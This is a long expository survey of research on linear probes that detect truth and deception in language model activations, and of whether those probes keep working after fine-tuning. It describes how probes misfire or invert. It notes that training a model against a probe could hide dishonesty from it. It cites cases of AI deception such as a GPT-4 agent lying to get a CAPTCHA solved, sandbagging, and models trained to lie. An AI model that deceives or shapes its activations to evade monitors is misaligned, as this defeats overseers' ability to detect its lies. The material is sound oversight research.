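# Training Language Models So That Their Honesty-Relevant Internal States Stay Linearly Readable

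## Linear probes and the case for reading honesty from inside a model

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from the numbers a neural network computes internally. Researchers fit such probes to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to detect whether a statement is false or an answer is deceptive. A model's honesty-relevant states are the internal information it carries about whether a statement is true, what the model takes to be true, or whether it is set to mislead. Such a state is linearly readable if a linear probe can recover it on examples that were not used to fit the probe. Developers want these states to stay readable as training continues, but this is hard because training changes the numbers that the probe reads.

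### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds a correction to the vector it receives, so a vector h leaves the layer as roughly h + r(h), where r(h) is the correction. This running sum is called the residual stream, and the vector in it at one layer for one token is called an activation. In GPT-3, a model from 2020, each activation has 12,288 numbers. Part of each layer, the attention mechanism, brings in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the full stop of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

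A single number in an activation rarely represents one concept. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, review evidence that many individual neurons become active for several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. A common hypothesis is that networks store concepts as directions, which are patterns across all the numbers in an activation. A network can then hold more concepts than it has neurons, because the directions need only be almost at right angles to one another. If the hypothesis is right, reading a concept means measuring how far an activation points along its direction.

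### Fitting a probe

Linear probes come from image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used them to find out how much each layer of a network had made available to a simple classifier. For a yes-or-no property, the probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

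Suppose activations had only two numbers, and a probe for true statements had w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A statement with activation (3, 1) would score 2×3 − 1×1 − 1 = 4, and one with activation (1, 2) would score 2×1 − 1×2 − 1 = −1. With the cut-off at zero, the probe would label the first statement true and the second false.

To find the probe's weights, researchers run labelled true and false statements through the model, save the activation at a chosen layer and token, and usually apply logistic regression. This method converts each score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so that 4 becomes 0.98 and −1 becomes 0.27. It then adjusts w and b to bring the probabilities closer to the labels. If the second statement was true, 0.27 is too low by 0.73. An adjustment with step size 0.1 adds 0.1 × 0.73 × (1, 2) to the weights and 0.1 × 0.73 to the constant, which raises the probability for the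 same activation to 0.36. Many such steps over all the examples produce the finished probe. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers and require that the measurement never influence the model.

A still simpler way to obtain w, which needs no optimisation, is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. If two true statements have activations (4, 1) and (2, 3), their average is (3, 2). If two false ones have (1, 2) and (1, 0), their average is (1, 1). The difference-of-means direction is then (2, 1). An activation's score is its dot product with this direction, so (2, 2) scores 2×2 + 1×2 = 6. The midpoint between the two averages scores 5.5, so (2, 2) falls just on the true side. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) computes a direction for correct answers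 this way from only fifty labelled examples.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, give a reason to prefer the simpler method, difference of means, when the direction itself is of interest. Suppose another feature also varies among the statements, and its direction is not quite orthogonal to the truth direction. Logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates the examples, so it tilts w to cancel the interference. This helps classification, but w no longer points along the truth direction. The difference of means still does, provided the other feature is equally common among true and false statements.

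Researchers commonly compare probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two true statements, the positive examples, score 4 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and −1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the classes very well but scores them in the wrong order. AUROC depends only on ranking, so adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged, although a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold would then flag almost everything.

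### Why the output may not be enough

Checking a model's honesty by reading its output is harder when the reader can't tell whether the text is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes how ordinary training can produce false text even in a model whose internal representations track the truth. A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions. A chatbot rewarded for engagement may learn to write compelling but false text. If human raters reward answers that look right, training will also reinforce the errors they miss. Burns and colleagues add that larger models probably won't solve this problem, because it comes from the training objective rather than the model's abilities.

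False output also has more than one cause, and the text alone may not show which one applies. Sometimes the model has no better information, but Marks and Tegmark note cases in which it apparently does. In one, assistants produced more falsehoods after reading a biography of a less-educated user. In another, a GPT-4-based agent got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision impairment. The agent had written in its private reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot, which exposed the lie, but models won't necessarily write down their reasons.

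A probe could supply evidence that does not depend on what the model says. It also needs little extra computation, because the model already computes its activations to produce an answer and the probe adds little more than a dot product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best probes, which are somewhat more elaborate than linear ones, performed comparably to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. That work informed probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. Those probes screen users' prompts for cyberattack requests, so they show that the technique is practical but leave open whether it works for honesty.

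Researchers disagree about how much more a probe can extract than the output already shows. The full title of *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* ends with "Mostly Not".

### The idea that truth has a direction

The hope of reading honesty from activations rests largely on a series of results that began in late 2022. Burns and colleagues wanted to find a model's representation of truth without telling the probe which statements were true, since for the questions that matter most nobody may have the labels. They took each yes-or-no question and wrote it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one of the two versions is true. They then searched for a linear probe whose probabilities for the two versions, p⁺ and p⁻, respect this fact. Their method, contrast-consistent search, minimises the sum of two terms:

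[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalizes a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25. Before fitting the probe, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from the "No" versions, so that the probe cannot succeed just by detecting the last word.

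Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the resulting probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. Logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%, so the unsupervised search missed a good deal of the information that a linear probe could recover. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real one, to induce the model to keep answering wrongly. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the pattern one would hope for, though it comes from a single model and an artificial kind of misdirection.

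Doubts arrived quickly. Azaria and Mitchell had trained classifiers on activations to predict whether statements were true, and Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that such classifiers failed on sentences containing "not". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows how complete this failure can be. Probes fitted to simple affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions in layers 4 to 10, which means that they systematically called true statements false. In the middle layers the problem went away. (The middle layers are also where *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that truth probes are most accurate.)

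Marks and Tegmark designed their study with these doubts in mind. They wrote simple, uncontroversial statements on several topics, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" or "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", along with negated versions, and ran them through the LLaMA-2 models. To choose where to probe, they swapped activations between two prompts, one ending with the claim that Toronto is in Canada and the other with the same claim about Chicago. Activations at the end of the statement influenced whether the model called it true. In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than") classified Spanish-English translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

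Such probes might be detecting likely wording instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to nonfactual text with probable or improbable endings, and these probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. *How High Is 0.6?*, a recheck from October 2026, tested whether wording alone could predict truth.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that probes transferred from number comparisons to translations with an accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.49 for wording alone. Other transfers went badly. Probes trained only on "larger than" statements scored 0.07 on "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

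Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use these directions. They added the truth direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's verdict moved towards the one it gives for true statements, with 0 for no movement and 1 for the whole distance. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85, while the logistic-regression direction from the same data scored 0.33, even though the two kinds of probe classified about equally well. So a probe can be accurate without finding the direction that most affects the model's output. Marks and Tegmark concede that simple statements cannot separate truth from similar properties such as "commonly believed", and researchers still disagree about what an honesty probe measures.

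*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a model trained only to predict text would encode truth. In the paper's training data, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so telling the two apart helps to predict what comes next. The paper's one-layer toy model first memorised individual facts, then learned over a longer period of training to separate true from false linearly. On this account, the encoding exists because it is useful for prediction. The training objective does not fix the encoding's direction or reward the model for keeping it there.

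### The training that comes afterwards

After a model has learned to predict text, the next training step is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the objective is still next-token prediction, but the loss is computed only on the response, not the user's prompt.

Fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, which takes a lot of computation. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small addition to it. The layer then uses W + BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-16 adapter for it trains only 131,072. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.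 Training so few weights can still change many activations, because each altered layer feeds all the later ones.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a human or another model preferred. In direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed, the model learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. For each response one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model in training and its probability under a fixed reference model. Call this number d. The loss for a pair is

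−log σ(β(d_preferred − d_rejected))

where σ is the same logistic function that turns a probe's score into a probability, and β is a constant that governs how strongly the reference model holds the new one back. Minimising the loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and a scorer, such as a reward model or an automatic check, gives each one a number. A policy gradient then changes the weights to make responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. In Lambert's notation, the change is proportional to Ψ ∇log π(a|s), where ∇log π(a|s) is the direction to move the weights to make response a to prompt s more probable, and Ψ measures how good the response was. The update uses the score but no information about how the scorer arrived at it.

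A model under this pressure can start producing odd text that happens to score well. To limit this, developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities and those of a reference model. If the reference model gives two possible next words a probability of 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is zero when the probabilities agree. The penalty depends only on output probabilities, and two models can assign identical probabilities to every text while their activations differ.

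Each of these methods produces a new version of the model, and Lambert reports that leading models now go through many rounds of training. A probe, however, is trained on activations from one version. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, describes activation monitors, such as probes, as tied to the representation geometry of one checkpoint. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) observes that developers often train these monitors once and leave them fixed while the model changes. Both papers find that fine-tuning can make a fixed probe less accurate.

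A developer with a good honesty probe may be tempted to train the model on the probe's score, by penalising answers that the probe flags. This violates Alain and Bengio's condition that the probe must not influence the model. Training can then lower the score by making the model more honest, or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects the dishonesty.

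## What an honesty probe reads: truth, belief, instruction or intent

Judging whether training has hidden a model's dishonesty from a probe requires knowing what the probe detected before that training. Researchers call their probes truth probes, lie detectors or deception probes, but these names are weak evidence of what the probes detect. A probe learns whatever predicts its labels, and in many datasets several properties predict them equally well.

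### Four candidates

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". A probe might flag this answer because it is false, or because the model believes it is false, having learned that the capital is Canberra. The probe might also flag it because it violates the developer's instructions in the system prompt, if those ask for correct answers. Or it might detect that the model intends to mislead the user.

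These properties go together in ordinary conversation because a helpful assistant gives the answer it believes, which is usually true and is also what the user wants. In less ordinary cases, an answer can have some of these properties without the others.

An honest mistake is a false statement that the model believes and makes without intending to mislead. A probe for truth should flag it, but a probe for belief or intent should not. *Believe It or Not* (2025) created such mistakes by implanting false facts in models, either through prompts or by fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Truth probes fitted on general knowledge then classified the implanted facts as true and their real counterparts as false, so the probes tracked the model's beliefs rather than the facts. This is useful for detecting lies, but such a probe won't detect a model's sincere errors. The implanted facts were not represented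 exactly like real ones, since a search of Llama 3.1 8B's activations found a direction that separated implanted falsehoods from genuine truths for most of the facts.

A model can also behave differently after a lie than after a mere falsehood. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) detected lies without using activations by asking the model unrelated follow-up questions and classifying its replies. When the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying.

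A model playing a medieval astronomer will say that the sun goes round the earth because the role calls for it, but it isn't obvious whether the model takes this to be true while in the role. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 historical personas. They scaled the scores of truth probes so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one 1. After fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers per persona, Llama 3.3 70B gave the persona's identity 98% of the time, but the scores of falsehoods that the historical figure would have believed rose by only 0.05.

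Sturgeon and Black's team compared the role-playing model with an emergently misaligned one, which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples had made broadly malicious. Both models assert falsehoods, but only the misaligned model came to represent them as much closer to true, with falsehoods about historical atrocities moving up by 0.28. When challenged, it stood by its false claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the role-playing model.

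In an instructed lie, the model usually knows the right answer but is instructed to give another. It is less clear whether the model intends to mislead, since a user who asks a chatbot to lie to them is not deceived by the result. Even so, much of the data for fitting deception probes consists of instructed lies or prompts that request them, because researchers can produce and label these in large numbers.

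The hardest case for a truth probe is a true statement meant to mislead. Asked whether it deleted a file, a model might reply that the server had a fault that morning, which is true but had nothing to do with the file. A probe that tracks only truth or belief would miss this deception, because the reply is true and the model believes it. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception in a way that would cover this case, as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate information so as to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false.

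Papers on lie detection do not share this definition. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) uses "lie" to mean any falsehood and makes no claim about intent, since the researchers wrote the models' answers in advance. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. By their definition, a model that says the earth is flat is lying even if the system prompt asked it to be a flat-earther, because the user reads the same falsehood either way. The same probe on the same model can therefore do well by one paper's definition and badly by another's.

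### Probes fitted on instructions

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to detect intent, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built two training sets. For the first, they told the model to be either honest or dishonest, inserted a true fact as its response, and fitted the probe to tell which instruction the model had received. The second consists of short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

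They then tested the probes on behaviour closer to what developers worry about, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations (sandbagging). The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers also tried difference-of-means probes and probes on features from sparse autoencoders, which break activations into more interpretable parts. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression was best at telling deceptive responses from unrelated chats, and the methods were about equal at telling them from honest responses.

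This transfer is impressive, given that the instruction-pair training set contains no lies. It is also the best evidence that a linear probe can pick up something like intent. Still, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, examined the method on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. The default prompts ask the model to pretend to be "an honest person" or "a deceptive person" making statements about the world. The same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", follows both prompts. Training uses no activations from the last five tokens, so in most cases the probe learns only from activations that come before the claim is complete. This pushes it to learn from the instruction rather than the content.

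Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the instruction pair, factual dataset, layer and token selection to find out which choices matter. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the dataset and 0.6% for the token selection. The researchers conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than content. However, a probe that detected only the instruction would also change most when the instruction changed, so this result doesn't distinguish between detecting intent and detecting the instruction.

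The default probe scored only 0.374 on a set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie about facts they know. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must choose between loyalty to the company and telling the truth. The model told the truth, and the probe flagged it as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may flag honest answers when the role calls for a lie. If so, it was detecting whether the model departed from the answer its role called for. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

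More specific instructions improved the probes' performance. Natarajan and colleagues wrote prompt pairs for sixteen kinds of deception, including white lies, exaggeration, partial truths and misleading someone by answering about something related. With a pair about lying under pressure, the AUROC on the MASK questions rose from 0.374 to 0.697. Using the best pair for each of ten datasets raised the mean AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but they picked those pairs after seeing the results. The later conference version, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, reports that the best single probe for all datasets improved the AUROC by only 0.032.

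Probes fitted on part of each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest in nine of the ten cases. So the information that separates honest from deceptive responses was linearly readable, even where the default probe mostly ranked them the wrong way round.

### When the labels leave the target open

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can score below 0.5 because of its training labels, rather than because the model hides the truth. In the study's game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Each prompt also randomly assigns two letters to the two answers, so that a probe cannot succeed just by predicting the next letter.

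Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe only on conversations with allies. This is a natural choice because developers have plenty of examples of a model behaving well and may have none of it deceiving anyone.

| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Score if the probe tracks the bit | Score if it tracks the prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | low | low |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | high | high |
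| Rival | 0 | 1 | low | high |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | high | low |

With allies, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, so labelling the examples by either gives the same labels and therefore the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing, and more conversations with allies would not remove it. With rivals, the two properties are opposites, so a probe that tracks the bit has an AUROC of 1 as a truth detector, and one that tracks the prescribed answer has an AUROC of 0.

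For any probe in between, the AUROC for truth and the AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to exactly one on rival conversations, because swapping the positive and negative labels turns every correctly ordered pair into an incorrectly ordered one.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals on every test trial. At the final layer, the probe fitted on conversations with allies averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on conversations with rivals across three training runs. By the rule above, the same probe scored 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals, with the true bit as the label, reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them, at least in this game.

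Aliasing can cause a probe to invert, but whether it does depends on the model and the layer. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and probes fitted on ally data still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth in those models. In the models where the probe inverted at the final layer, it worked perfectly at some earlier layer.

The same ambiguity can appear without training the model. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to lie to rivals, using 15 different wordings, and fitted a new ally-only probe for each. For one wording, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 on rival conversations, while a probe fitted under a reference wording and applied unchanged scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both probes had classified every held-out ally example correctly, so a validation set of honest behaviour could not have shown which was the better truth probe. The older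 probe is not always the better choice, however, because directions from the main game sometimes failed in a variant where new probes succeeded.

The perfect scores warrant some caution. The mixed probe needed labelled lies and had about twice as many training examples as the ally-only probe. The prompt also states the secret bit outright, so the probe may be reading a leftover copy. In a harder variant, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe then stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-9B before rising to 1.000, which suggests that it read something the model had computed. But no model lied reliably in that variant.

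The argument extends to instruction pairs. If half the examples carry an honest instruction and half a deceptive one, the label "deceptive instruction" agrees with "the model lied" at a rate of

½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the share of answers that are lies under that instruction. In the game, Llama-3.1-8B lied to rivals 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed in (0.882 + 0.688)/2, or about 78%, of cases. Gemma-9B followed both instructions perfectly, which gives 100%, and then no check on that data can tell a lie detector from an instruction detector. When researchers insert a true fact as the response, there is no lie to detect, and the probe's label can only be about the instruction.

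### Truth or compliance?

The secret-bit game is artificial, but von Klinski and colleagues found much the same confusion with more natural text. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, each of which answered factual questions once as an ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 personas with false beliefs, such as an astrologer or a phlogiston chemist. They then tested eight earlier probes, most of which separated true from false answers on Llama 3.3 70B with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94.

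But a probe could separate the true and false responses by system prompt alone, because every false response followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt. So the researchers placed both responses after the persona prompt. The probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fitted on instruction pairs fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and their role-play probe fell from 0.941 to 0.819. Another probe, which reads the activations after the model answers the question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. A probe fitted on plain true and false statements in chat format hardly changed (0.899 to 0.885).

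Another test checked whether the probes track truth or compliance with instructions. The prompt is to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe scores both "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes tended to rank the wrong answer in the right brackets higher, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39. The exception had an AUROC of 0.956, but it had tended to rank responses in the wrong order on the ordinary role-play data.

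The remedy resembles the mixed probe of the secret-bit game. Von Klinski and colleagues took simple true and false statements, added questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer, and labelled every response by whether it was factually correct. The resulting probe scored 0.976 when both responses were under the persona prompt. It also scored perfectly on the compliance test, which is less surprising because they had designed the training data for it. Probes may have other confusions that nobody has tested yet. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on compliance and two similar tests, but scored 0.171 when both responses were under the persona prompt.

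### How far one direction reaches

Even a probe with the right target may work only in some layers, for some tasks or under some prompts. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* traces the early-layer inversion on negated statements to a direction that represents truth differently for affirmative and negated sentences. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, compared with about 10% for a general direction that represents truth the same way in both. The two were about equal at layer 12, and by the middle layers the general direction explained more.

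A model's capability also affects whether a truth probe generalizes. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a probe as working if its AUROC was above 0.5, which is a low bar. The probes worked on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B and all six for the instruction-tuned 70B model. The 8B model was probed at layer 12, where the general direction is only beginning to dominate, so a later layer might have done better. As a control, they gave the 8B model random weights, and the AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, which shows that the probes were reading something the model had learned.

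Harder tasks cause different failures. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe fitted on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, carried over well to simple facts about cities, with a mean AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25. A probe fitted on statements about how many of two cities lie in a country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe fitted on the longer lists scored 0.82. Probes fitted on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. The labels are the correct answers, and the study did not check what the models would have answered. A low score may therefore mean that the model could not work out the answer and so had no correct belief for the probe to read.

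Small changes to the prompt can also change the truth direction. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the direction for simple facts became almost orthogonal to the one fitted on the bare statement. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) fits a separate probe for each type of instruction, using as labels the "True" or "False" that the model is supposed to output. These labels at least make it clear that the probe is trained to predict the answer, which is the opposite of the truth under a deceptive instruction.

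For deception, the differences between datasets are larger still. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their scores fell sharply when the style of the text changed. Training on more varied styles brought the mean AUROC on unseen styles to between 0.979 and 0.983, which suggests that the problem was narrow training data rather than the weakness of linear probes. A single direction reached only 0.61 to 0.80, and recovering the signal took five or more dimensions. Kumar also ruled out that the probes were merely measuring the model's uncertainty about its next word.

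A deception probe trained on one dataset can get the order backwards on another, so that it tends to score honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. A LessWrong post, *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes*, took probes trained on role-play and tested them on sandbagging responses from five models. Every AUROC was below 0.28, and reversing the sign of the scores raised them to between 0.73 and 0.84. Reversing the sign isn't a practical fix, because nobody can know it is needed without labelled examples of the new kind of deception.

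Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, contains a range of lies that open-weight models produced themselves, sorted by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. In one part, a model tries to convince the user that it is human. In another, a fine-tuned model conceals the user's gender. Others put the model in a harmful context, such as a request for help with a bioweapon, where it picks a wrong answer or falsely denies knowing something.

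In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested six kinds of probe on these four parts with Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, at two depths in the model. Average AUROCs were between 0.41 and 0.48, but scores varied widely between parts. Logistic regression scored 0.76 at the shallower depth and 0.84 at the deeper one in the game of convincing the user, and 0.14 and 0.13 on denials of dangerous knowledge. More complex probes did not help consistently.

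The result for denials would make sense if the probe tracked compliance, because a model that denies having dangerous knowledge is doing what its safety training taught it. Moustafa and colleagues do not test this explanation. They also fitted a separate probe on half of each dataset, after asking the model whether its last response was deceptive, and it averaged 0.93 on the other half. So the lies left a linear trace, although a probe fitted on one dataset may also learn that dataset's quirks.

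*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* finds that this is a common problem. The directions that a deception probe weights most heavily appear to encode surface features of its training set, while other directions still distinguish deception from honesty in new data. A language model judged which directions were likely to transfer. Keeping only those directions closed 78% of the gap to the best possible choice on a test with insider-trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging.

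### Decodable is not the same as used

A probe can read a property correctly from activations although the model makes no use of the direction in question. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain one way in which this happens. They study regression probes, which predict a number instead of a yes or no. If one describes the activations by directions that vary independently of one another, the weight that the probe puts on each direction is

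weight = covariance with the target / (variance of the direction + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, the fit is ordinary least squares. With it, it is called ridge regression.

If activations have a variance of only 0.0001 along a direction that the model never uses, and the target has variance 1, chance alone will give that direction a covariance with the target of about 0.0001 in a sample of 8,000. Without a penalty, its weight is 0.0001/0.0001 = 1, while a direction that the model does use, with variance 4 and covariance 1, gets a weight of only 0.25. Setting λ to 10,000 adds λ/n = 1.25 to each variance. This reduces the weight on the unused direction to 0.00008, but the weight on the used one only to 0.19.

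To see whether this happens in practice, Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. They then took two people born in different decades, copied the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction into the other's, and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. The unpenalised probe fitted the data best, with a mean squared error of 0.07 compared with 0.25 for the ridge probe. But copying along the unpenalised probe's direction left the error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Copying along the ridge probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction optimised to change the output.

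In Llama-2-7B, the unpenalised probe's error rose to 0.38 on new examples, which revealed the problem. In a small transformer trained on a toy problem, however, the unpenalised probe predicted new examples better than the ridge probe, but its direction still had virtually no effect on the output. So good performance on unseen data does not show that the model uses a probe's direction. These experiments do not concern honesty, and the theory does not directly apply to logistic regression, which most honesty probes use.

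But truth probes show a similar gap between how accurately a direction detects truth and how much it changes a model's answers. Marks and Tegmark found this gap when they compared two directions that were about equally accurate. In the secret-bit game, Jayabahu took the direction of the mixed probe, which had a perfect score, and added it to the activations of the Gemma model that always lied to rivals. At most 2 in 1,000 answers became truthful. In a Gemma model that lied because of its instructions, the ally-only direction changed answers far more than the mixed direction did, although it was much worse at detecting truth.

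A monitor can use any direction that carries the right information whenever the model lies, even if the model doesn't use that direction. But if the output doesn't depend on a direction, training does little to preserve it.

### What a readability goal has to specify

Developers can test whether a model's honesty stays readable only after they specify which property should stay readable. For a developer who wants to catch deliberate falsehoods, the most practical choice is the model's belief. The developer then needs a way to establish what the model believes without using the probe. Von Klinski and colleagues ask each question five times under a plain assistant prompt and keep only the questions that the model answers correctly. After further training, a developer would have to ask again. Otherwise an answer that reflects a new belief would count as a lie, and the probe would appear to have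 missed it.

A probe that detects whether a model believes what it says misses true statements meant to mislead. Detecting intent would require examples in which the honest and deceptive responses are equally true, and these are harder to collect and label than false statements about cities.

The test set must also include cases where truth, belief, instruction and intent don't all align. These should include lies that the prompt requests, truthful answers that break an instruction, and honest mistakes. Without them, training that only makes the model more or less obedient could shift the probe's scores and look like a change in honesty. Whether to also use labels for these properties to train the model for readability is a separate decision.

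The developer then has to specify the layer, the token, and the range of tasks and prompts, and decide whether the original probe must keep working or a refitted one will do. A complete goal might require the original probe, at a fixed layer, to rank answers that agree with the model's current belief above answers that contradict it. The AUROC would have to be at least 0.95 on instructed lies, role-play and negated statements that the probe was not fitted to. An AUROC of 0.95 on ordinary true and false sentences would be much easier to achieve, and a model could meet that standard even if the probe scored its instructed lies as honest.

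## Degrees of readability: which monitor still works after training

A developer who wants a model's honesty to stay readable has to decide how much of the monitor may change. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained models with penalties based on activations, then tested which monitors could still detect the penalised concept. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, they distinguish five levels of readability. Each level lets the developer change one more part of the original monitor, starting with its direction and ending with the model it reads.

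### Five levels of monitoring

| Level | Monitor after training | What success shows | Fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original probe, unchanged | The property is still readable where the probe looks | None to run it, some to check it |
| 2 | Refitted linear probe, same layer | The layer still encodes the property linearly, perhaps in a new direction | Enough to fit and test a linear probe |
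| 3 | Nonlinear probe, same layer | The layer still contains the information | Usually more, because the probe has more parameters |
| 4 | Probe on another layer | The property is readable somewhere in the model | One set serves all layers, with some held out to check the chosen one |
| 5 | Another model that reads the text | The input or output gives the property away | Labelled texts to test it |

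Success at level 1 is the most convenient outcome because the developer can leave the monitor running. It does not show that the alarm threshold is still right, or that the probe would catch kinds of dishonesty the model has newly learned.

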